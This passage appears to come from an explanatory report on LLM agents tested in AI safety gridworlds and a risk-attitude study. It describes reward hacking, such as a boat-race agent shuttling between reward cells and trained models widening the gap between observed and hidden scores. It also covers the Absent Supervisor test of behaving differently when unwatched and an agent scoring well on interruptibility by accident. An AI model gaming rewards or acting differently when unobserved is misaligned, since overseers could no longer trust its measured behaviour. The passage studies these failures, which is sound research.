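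Absent Supervisor is similar to the two-route grid. A short path leads through a hazardous area and a longer one goes around it. The agent loses observed reward for taking the short path only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score counts the violation either way. All four models preferred the short path whether or not a supervisor was there. Çağatan and Zhao classify this as specification gaming, another term for reward hacking, but ignorance explains the pattern at least as well. An agent exploiting the supervisor's absence would take the detour when the supervisor was present, and these agents didn't. Nobody had told them what the hazardous area meant, so they may have just taken the shortest way to what looked like a goal.

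The boat race gives better evidence of how much of the failure is due to missing information. The boat should complete laps around a track, but it earns reward for entering certain cells. GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two cells, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. When the researchers told a third model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Stating the goal therefore closed a large part of the gap to the maximum of about 45. The rest must have another cause, since the model had been told the goal.

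In Distributional Shift, GPT-5-mini's failure came from an error about its position, not about the goal. Lava appears in different places from one board to the next, and the model correctly identified the lava symbols in its reasoning. In one episode it went around the lava and reached the goal. In another, it was directly below a lava cell, but its reasoning wrongly placed it in line with the safe gap, and it moved up into the lava. A more cautious rule for unknown rewards wouldn't have helped, because the model's reasoning already treated lava as something to avoid. Better tracking of its position would help, as would staying an extra cell away from lava in case of error, which is caution about movement rather than about values.

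A good score can also be misleading. In Safe Interruptibility, the agent should not resist being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about as high as possible because it mistook the interruption symbol for an object to collect and walked into it. This behavior was safe on this board but could be harmful on one where the symbol marked something else.

All four models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the navigation errors in particular may not carry over to current agents. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward, which widened the gap between observed and hidden scores. The models settled early on strategies that earned some reward and didn't discover the safer ones. Neither using larger models nor encouraging exploration fixed this.

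An experiment outside gridworlds shows how to separate misjudging a risk from being willing to take it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people tasks in steering a drone, sorting patients by urgency and investing money. Each participant first rated how risky the situation was and then chose an action. Either answer can go wrong on its own. When Qwen3-Max rated the same drone situation repeatedly, its ratings varied by about 52% of their average, but it always chose the same level of risk for a given rating, so it needed steadier judgment of the situation rather than a different attitude to risk. Grok 4's ratings varied less in that task, but its choices for similar ratings matched only 78% of the time.

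Gridworld researchers could ask an agent similar questions before each move: where it is, what the next cell contains, and how much the owner would mind if it crossed that cell. In the lava episode, the agent would have answered the first question incorrectly. On the two-route grid, an agent could answer the first two correctly and still be unsure about the third. Only uncertainty about the third question calls for one of the decision rules for unknown reward weights.
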